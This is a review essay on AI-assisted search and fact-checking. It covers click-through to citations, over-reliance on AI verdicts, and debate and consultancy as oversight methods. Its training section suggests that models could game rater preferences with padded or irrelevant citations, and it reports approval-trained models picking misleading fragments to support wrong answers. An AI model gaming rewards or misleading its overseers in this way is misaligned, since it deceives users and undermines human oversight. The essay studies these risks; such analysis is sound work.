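The 1% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults for a month. About 18% of their 68,879 distinct Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They also stopped browsing more often after seeing a summary (26% versus 16%).

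Pew probably missed some clicks. It reran the searches in April to find out which links each page contained, and some results would have changed since March. It also recorded at most three links from each summary. But even if the true rate were several times higher, clicks on cited sources would still be rare.

The searches that trigger a summary also differ from those that don't, for example by being longer and more often phrased as questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the difference in clicks remained after they controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits. They note that they still cannot conclude from their data that the summaries caused the difference.

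In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in the US, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved everything else up. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

On searches that would normally trigger an overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks to outside sites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it appeared, a drop of 38%. The overviews also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that did not trigger an overview, which is evidence that the overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

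These click rates are much higher than Pew's, probably because Agarwal and Sen recruited active desktop users and counted every click, while Pew looked only at the next page a person visited.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, and the first few ordinary results lost the most clicks. Those results may include pages that the overview didn't cite, so someone who stops at the overview sees less of the evidence that the AI left out. The people who still clicked through don't seem to have checked more carefully. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that these people spent about as long on the outside site whether or not they had seen an overview.

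Stephanie Wang and colleagues published a similar experiment with 1,100 people in August 2026. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, reports that removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points. Restricting people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, lowered that share by 18.8 points. People in AI Mode also trusted the information less, and some complained about the range of sources. So people may click less without trusting the answers more.

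Readers also rarely opened citations before AI answers existed. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) found in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* that about one in 300 views of English Wikipedia pages led to a click on a reference. Clicks were more common on shorter and lower-quality pages, which suggests that readers turned to the references when the article did not tell them enough. This rate is only loosely comparable with Pew's 1%, because visiting an encyclopedia article is different from running a search.

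### Why a low click rate is not proof of misplaced trust

Many search answers are not worth checking. Someone who looks up how many grams are in an ounce can read the answer and move on. Search researchers call this "good abandonment". Even with the overviews hidden, more than half of the relevant searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment led to no outside click. People were about as satisfied with their searches whether the overviews were shown or hidden.

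Other people may check somewhere else. In Pew's data, around two-thirds of all searches ended with the person continuing on Google or going to a site not among the links. Some of these people may have been looking for a second opinion, though we can't tell from the data how many. A second opinion may be the better check, because the AI did not choose it. Also, many clicks aren't checks, since people click to buy something or to read more.

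Whether people check the answers likely to be wrong matters more than how often they open sources. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them are wrong, and opening a source would expose any of the errors. If people open a source for ten answers chosen at random, they will catch about one error. If they somehow choose only wrong answers, they will catch ten and miss the other 90. People who rarely open sources may therefore still judge well which answers to check, but opening few sources limits how many errors they can catch that way.

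Browsing data do not record which answers were wrong, so they cannot show how well people choose which answers to check. Researchers have deliberately given people answers with bad citations and measured how much they trusted those answers.

### Do bad citations raise trust too?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

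References raised the score by 0.09 points, a small effect. When Li and Aral analysed the nine questions separately, the effect was statistically significant for only three. One of the three was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer wrongly included measures against deflation and cited an article about fighting deflation, but the references still made people trust the answer more.

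To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower, which could easily be chance. Li and Aral concluded that references raise trust whether or not they are valid.

This conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Allowing for sampling error, one bad link could have removed about half of the trust that the references added, and a link to an irrelevant page could have removed all of it. The altered answers also kept their other references, so the test does not show how people would react if every reference were bad.

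Most participants probably never opened the bad links. They clicked only 0.33 more times on average on pages with references than on pages without them, so they seem to have opened no links on most pages. They clicked most on the first question they saw, but a bad link there did not noticeably reduce trust either. Participants also received a fixed payment, which gave them little reason to check carefully.

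People did react to a warning they could see without clicking. Another group saw answers with some claims highlighted in orange, which meant that Google had found different content or nothing relevant. Some of these answers also had claims highlighted in green, which meant that Google had found similar content. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. Both effects are larger than the effect of adding references. Li and Aral did not test whether the highlighting helped people tell true claims from false ones.

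### What happens when people look at the citation?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search had found for the answer, while others got citations taken at random from other participants' questions.

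Answers with no citations had an average rating of 7.73, those with one had 8.10, and those with five had 8.17. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust. But their regression implies an increase of only about 0.13 points over no citations, compared with 0.39 for relevant ones. The 0.13 increase is probably too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

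It is also unclear why participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it. They did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same. For checking to explain the whole 0.27-point gap, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Part of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups of participants.

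People who checked a citation also tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues attribute this to people checking when they already have doubts, since trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. But participants rated their trust after checking, so what they found could also have lowered it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

If the first explanation is right, people are taking some care in choosing what to check, although their doubts may not match the AI's errors. Spotting a bad citation does not seem to have made them more wary, because ratings did not fall noticeably on later questions.

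Both experiments took place in spring 2024, and people who now use AI answers every day may react differently. Neither experiment measured how accurately people judge a claim after reading the evidence for it.

### What do users reward?

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models that could search the web, shown side by side, and could vote for the better one. The site collected more than 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

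Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. The researchers then added features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to see whether they helped predict the winner:

log odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + coefficient × (difference in the feature between A's answer and B's)

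A coefficient of zero means the feature did not help predict the vote. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature won more often. The researchers normalised the differences, so a coefficient gives the effect of one normalised unit, not of one extra citation. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance of winning when the two models are otherwise evenly matched.

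| Feature that answer A has more of | Coefficient | A's chance of winning with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 58% |
| Citations of any kind | 0.21 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.27 | 57% |

Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no statistically significant effect.

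The result does not prove that adding an irrelevant citation wins votes. Users also preferred longer answers, which tend to contain more citations of every kind, so length may account for part of both coefficients. The comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations used only about 800 conversations. An AI model did the labelling, and human experts checked a subset.

Many of the irrelevant citations would also have been hard to spot. Miroyan and colleagues inspected them and found sources that were loosely related to the claim and claims that went slightly beyond the source. Even a user who opened the page might have accepted some of these.

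Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, while Search Arena's users preferred answers with more citations. The findings may differ partly because Search Arena showed two answers side by side, which makes a difference in the number of citations easier to see.

### What this could mean for training

RLHF relies on comparisons much like these. If raters reward answers just for having citations, an AI can earn a higher reward by adding more of them, whether or not they support its claims. This is an inference from the voting data, since Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on the votes.

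A reward model that learned exactly the preferences in the table would still score supporting citations slightly higher than irrelevant ones, but the difference would be too small to give the AI much reason to look for them. A page that supports a claim may take several searches to find, while a loosely related page is usually easy to find and would score almost as high. The AI might then add many weak citations, each of which would make the answer look better supported to a reader who does not open the links.

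RLHF experiments by Wen and colleagues provide some related evidence. A reward based on votes from Chatbot Arena, which is part of the same site as Search Arena, made a model's wrong answers more convincing, but the experiments did not measure the effect of citations.

The problem may be smaller when raters must check whether sources support the claims, as WebGPT's raters did, because they have more reason to read a reference than a volunteer who only picks the better answer. Developers could also add an automated support check to the reward, so that irrelevant citations add nothing to it. Miroyan and colleagues similarly suggest combining a model of human preferences with objective measures, such as whether citations match their claims.

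In Search Arena's votes, users slightly favoured answers that cited social media, blogs and community platforms, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues think Wikipedia may do worse because its articles are often long and broad, and less useful for recent news. An AI trained on these votes might cite more sites where anyone can publish a page, which would make it easier for outsiders to plant evidence.

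## What do people conclude after reading the evidence an AI found?

Experiments suggest that evidence an AI found can help people judge a claim more accurately, at least when they are new to the task. But when the AI also gives its own verdict or explanation, people tend to follow it even when it is wrong.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, in cases the person would have judged better alone. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting the AI when it is right.

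Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 claims correctly. A person working alone judges 70 correctly, including 14 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, the same person correctly judges 76 of the 80 claims the AI gets right, but only 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. The person's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but they catch 10 fewer of the AI's errors. Researchers therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

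A person who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not always show over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person's first judgment was right and they then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Other researchers compare people with and without the AI's help. Some count every agreement with a wrong answer as over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as an approximation.

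### The Google DeepMind experiment

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of their AI assistant's output people should see. The assistant finds quotations for human fact-checkers. The test used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The assistant ran 50 times on each sentence. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that answer. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for crowdworkers without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore let the assistant decide the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people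 with these 280.

The study compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help from the assistant. Eight saw different parts of its output, such as its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. People in every group could search the web themselves, and the display warned them that the assistant's information might be misleading.

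| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper gives overall accuracy without assistance as 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The 67.3% is consistent with the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

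Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people were much less accurate than they would have been without help. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also led people to over-rely on the AI. Warnings and the option to search the web did not prevent over-reliance.

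The overall gain from the evidence is not firmly established. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, and with that many comparisons, one result at this level (p = 0.023) could fairly easily occur by chance. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than most of the other forms of help.

In a follow-up, several people judged each sentence while viewing the evidence. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the sentences it was more confident about gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But some of those people had already done the task in earlier rounds, and the researchers had chosen the 62% cutoff using the same sentences.

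Practice did matter in a later round. People from the same pool, now more experienced, judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly with no help, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The evidence may have helped beginners make judgments they had not yet learned to make on their own.

### What if the assistant had wanted agreement?

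These results are limited mainly because Jain and colleagues trained their assistant to find reputable evidence, not to persuade people. It learned from demonstrations by human fact-checkers, who searched for evidence for and against each claim. Human approval had some influence, because a reward model trained on the same fact-checkers' preferences chose which output to display. But those fact-checkers had taken a detailed tutorial and done the task themselves, so they were probably less easily persuaded by a weak quotation than an ordinary user would be.

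Jain and colleagues classified each case by the assistant's final verdict, and they point out that the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. An assistant might find a passage that disproves a sentence and then misread it, but a person who saw only the passage could get the answer right. This may explain why the evidence did no harm in those cases.

A system trained to win approval might choose different passages. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, such a model picked fragments that seemed to support its wrong answers. Hiding such a system's verdict might not help much, because the quotations would still seem to support the wrong answer. Researchers could test this by training one assistant to find good evidence and another to win people's agreement, then showing people only the quotations each one chose.

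### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment also found that raw evidence misled people less than an AI's account of it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia articles and written them to be hard to check, and half were false.

A retrieval system picked the ten Wikipedia paragraphs most relevant to each claim. ChatGPT then used them to judge whether the claim was true or false and wrote a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. Each group of 16 people saw something different.

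| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), although the two groups made very different mistakes. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages.

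When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both the passages and its explanation were still less accurate than people who saw only the passages, though the groups were too small for that difference to be reliable. Those who saw both spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the passages. Quotations may even have made the explanations more persuasive. Participants often said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

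*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) adds a comparison with the full document. People checked AI-generated answers about as well with passages from a search tool as with the full document, and they worked faster. They were also fast with an AI's explanation, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

In both studies, an ordinary retrieval tool chose passages by how well they matched the wording or meaning of the query, not by whether they supported a particular answer. Even so, in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and people did worse on those claims. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but judged the claim true anyway.

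People who read passages were more confident than those who read only explanations, including when they were wrong. Reading the evidence may therefore make people more confident in a conclusion even when the AI has left some evidence out.

### When the evidence is on the same screen

People rarely click through to the sources of ordinary search answers, but they look at evidence much more often when it is part of the task. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

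Participants accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. Unlike in the previous experiments, explanations did not significantly increase acceptance of wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues think access to the evidence helped people assess the AI more critically. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done without it. Rejecting a verdict meant choosing to do more research, so someone who rejected a wrong verdict may have had doubts without knowing the right answer.

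Explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less.

Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained that they could not fully trust documents without knowing where they came from. Some looked for other signs of quality, most often statistics, which are a poor substitute for knowing the source because someone who plants a page can easily invent them.

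### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

People can do their own research and still trust a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first estimated the probability that each of two answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

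After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them distinguish the two a little. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. That justifies slightly more confidence, but not the average increase for wrong answers. Suppose people start out 75% confident, and that 20 minutes of research would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should become about 79% confident. But average confidence across the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because it would drop to zero for the fifth that the research exposed.

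Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants may have treated support for any part of GPT-4's argument as support for its conclusion. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the pages people found for some of those 12 may have been misleading or too hard for a non-expert to interpret.

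Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research. These did not improve their accuracy. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4's answer, and sometimes its suggestions, influenced what people looked for, but it did not choose the pages they read.

### Arguments for both answers

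A natural remedy is to show people the best argument for each side. Three of these experiments tried this with fixed arguments instead of several rounds of replies. Showing both sides generally reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, people who read two opposing explanations were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who read one. When the usual verdict was right, people who read two explanations were right 73% of the time, compared with 87% for people who read one. ChatGPT was right much more often than it was wrong, so people who read two explanations were less accurate overall.

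Recchia and colleagues describe a similar result in the extended version of their paper. In their study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about difficult problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but in the planned analysis the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. The probability estimates of those who read the arguments were also slightly worse by a standard measure.

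In the DeepMind experiment, showing people two opposing outputs neither helped them when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups. This was a weak test of showing both sides, because Jain and colleagues had not trained the assistant to argue for both. The display also had twice as much text as the next longest one, and people may have ignored it.

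Reading arguments for both sides hides which answer the AI favours. This protects people when the AI is wrong, but removes a useful clue when the AI is usually right. People then have to judge which argument is better, and ChatGPT could often write a convincing one for the wrong side. When supporting the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it simply asserted that he did and cited Wikipedia.

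Some of the benefit may also come from the model arguing badly. In about 27% of the reasons they gave for their decisions, participants said both explanations had led to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to dispute. A more persuasive model would probably give fewer of these clues.

### Is over-reliance a bias or a way to save effort?

Researchers disagree about why people follow wrong advice from an AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, mainly blame quick, intuitive thinking. They argue that people rarely examine each explanation. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, and an explanation may improve that impression whatever it contains.

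*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither.

There is a good case for deferring to an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice was 75% accurate, people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, always agreeing with ChatGPT would have given 78% accuracy, higher than people achieved by reading either the passages or the explanations. If people's accuracy rates in that experiment stayed the same, explanations would give better overall results than passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time.

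Checking everything is also unrealistic. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they checked more when an error would have worse consequences. Others said they checked when an answer seemed strange, which would miss wrong answers that sound plausible.

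Deferring to the AI may be sensible for someone who just wants the best answer, but it defeats the purpose of human oversight, because a checker who always agrees catches no errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggest that participants may have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy would produce good results without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning, and it would stop helping once the model knew everything the person knew.

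### Changing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. In most of them, participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit the AI recommended, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. The path went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong.

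When people saw only the AI's recommendation, they accepted wrong exits more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in hard ones, where it saved people the most work. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow and did not have this benefit. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

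People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results are hard to explain if over-reliance is just a fixed habit.

The DeepMind experiment did not find the same effect of money as the maze study. Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. Among people with no assistance, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% versus 61.4%). But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The two studies set up their bonuses differently, so the results do not directly conflict. A reward for accuracy may do little for someone who tries harder but cannot find the error.

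Mazes also differ from most factual questions in that anyone who follows the whole path can see whether it works, and every wrong path contained a visible mistake. If an AI cites three genuine trials that favour a drug, those trials may contain no mistakes, and making them easier to read would not reveal the trials it left out.

### Asking people to judge first

Buçinca and colleagues tried three designs to make people think before they followed the AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a replacement. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

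The AI's mistakes in this experiment were omissions. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to list the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing a different one. The participants could see the whole meal, so they had the evidence they needed to notice the omission. Without the AI, people identified the right ingredient in these meals 49% of the time. When they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, the rate fell to 8%. With the three new designs, it was 27%.

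The new designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy barely changed (57% versus 56%), which implies people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than a short delay.

People also found these designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less. A company that relies on user ratings might therefore remove the features that protect its users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that too much interruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

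The benefits also differed between people. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy demanding thinking improved on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, while the others did not improve significantly. Both groups got better at identifying the ingredient.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can only help much if that judgment is somewhat accurate. Recchia and colleagues asked people for an initial estimate in both of their experiments. In the one with 192 people, those first answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing between two options. People with so little basis for their own answer have little reason to reject a confident answer from an AI.

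Another option is to keep the AI's answer hidden and ask people to work on parts of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared these approaches on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The study interprets this gap as over-reliance, although people did no worse than they would have alone. People who worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same gap.

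## Does a second AI arguing the other side correct the selection?

If an AI cites only the three studies out of ten that favour the migraine drug, a second AI that has read all ten and gains by proving the first one wrong has a reason to show the other seven. Economic models of competing senders suggest that this kind of competition can reveal the whole truth under the right conditions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a similar contest for training AI systems that know more than the people judging them.

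"AI Safety via Debate" proposes a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that AI. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each AI does best by telling the truth, because the other would expose a lie.

Irving and colleagues explain what the opponent adds with an analogy from complexity theory. Let H(q, x) mean that the judge accepts an answer to question q after seeing evidence x. An AI working alone only has to find some evidence that the judge accepts:

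there is an x such that H(q, x)

An AI with an opponent needs evidence that the judge still accepts after any reply y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y)

An AI can make a drug that does not work look effective by showing a judge only the three favourable studies out of ten. A second AI arguing the other side can correct this if it can reply with the other seven and the judge understands them. Further rounds of replies let the same judge settle harder problems, at least in theory and if both AIs argue as well as possible.

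The judge does not need to see all the evidence. In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and its opponent recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches or the weather. The debate covers only the point still in dispute, so it can be short even when there is a very large amount of evidence.

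### Recognising a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The game had four steps:

1. Two players see the whole image, while the judge sees none of it.
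2. One player claims the true digit and the other claims a false one.
3. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six (or four). They choose which pixels to reveal but cannot alter them.
4. The judge scores the two claimed digits on the revealed pixels, and the player with the higher score wins.

The players were search programs that tried out thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge's scores. For each image, Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a success only if the honest player won every game. The honest player succeeded on 88.9% of images when the judge saw six pixels and 85.2% when it saw four. The judge did much better than with random pixels, even though half of its evidence came from a player trying to fool it.

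The liar had to name its digit at the start, which gave the honest player a specific claim to refute. When the liar could instead win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels in the pen stroke. An honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. GopherCite had a similar difficulty, since a short quotation rarely shows that something is absent.

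### What if one player chooses all the evidence?

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. An AI that picks its own citations is more like a single player who chooses every pixel. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a later version of the experiment that includes this case. The judge saw four of the 36 blocks in each image. A single agent named a digit and chose the four blocks that made the judge most confident in that digit. The agent gained by convincing the judge, whether or not the digit was right.

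On MNIST, the agent named the right digit 90.4% of the time. This rose to 95.3% when an opponent chose two of the four blocks. The opponent helped much more on a version of MNIST altered so that simple patterns no longer distinguished the digits, raising accuracy from 72.0% to 93.3%. Across six sets of images, the opponent added between 4.8 and 22.9 percentage points.

Most of this gain came from undoing the harm of selection. When the experimenters averaged the judge's scores over every possible set of four blocks, the top-scoring digit was right for 93.5% of the ordinary MNIST images and 94.7% of the altered ones. Debate came close to these figures but hardly improved on them. Averaging works well here because a random part of a digit is usually evidence for the true answer, whereas a few random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about its plot.

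Adding an opponent no longer helped when the judge could learn how the agent selected its evidence. The experimenters trained new judges on blocks chosen by the agents, told them which digit the agent had claimed, and corrected them with the true answer. The single agent then named the right digit on 94.4% of MNIST images, and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. This fits the earlier calculation that a checker who knows the selection rule can discount the evidence correctly. People who check AI answers do not get thousands of practice cases with correct answers, so their situation is probably closer to that of the untrained judge.

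When an opponent is present, a judge can also accept some statements without seeing the evidence for them. Irving and colleagues played a game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each player could reveal one pixel. Players could also state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If the statement was false, the opponent could reveal that pixel and win, so the judge had reason to believe a statement that the opponent did not challenge. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they did not run a formal experiment.

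### Arguing over a story the judge cannot read

The first experiments with written arguments had people play the AIs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long passage to write a convincing argument for either the right answer or a wrong one. Other people read an argument for each side and chose between the two answers, but they did no better than people who saw no arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy was again about the same whether or not people saw the arguments.

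A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same test in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three differences that may explain the change. The 2023 judges could not read the story, whereas the earlier judges could read it briefly. The 2023 judges could also question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

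Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In each turn they could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. Software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person who had read the story defended an answer to a judge, who could ask questions. The answer was right half of the time. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both set-ups.

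Consultancy is the most direct measure of one-sided selection in these experiments. The consultant has access to all the evidence and chooses every passage the judge sees, but cannot alter the quotations. When the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, the judge's error rate shows how often this selection is enough to mislead. The measure is imperfect because the consultant can also make false statements about the story in its own words.

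Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups of sessions also differed in timing and participants.

Debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% versus 5.8% on average), yet judges did better with debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it and did not, as in the game with the photographs.

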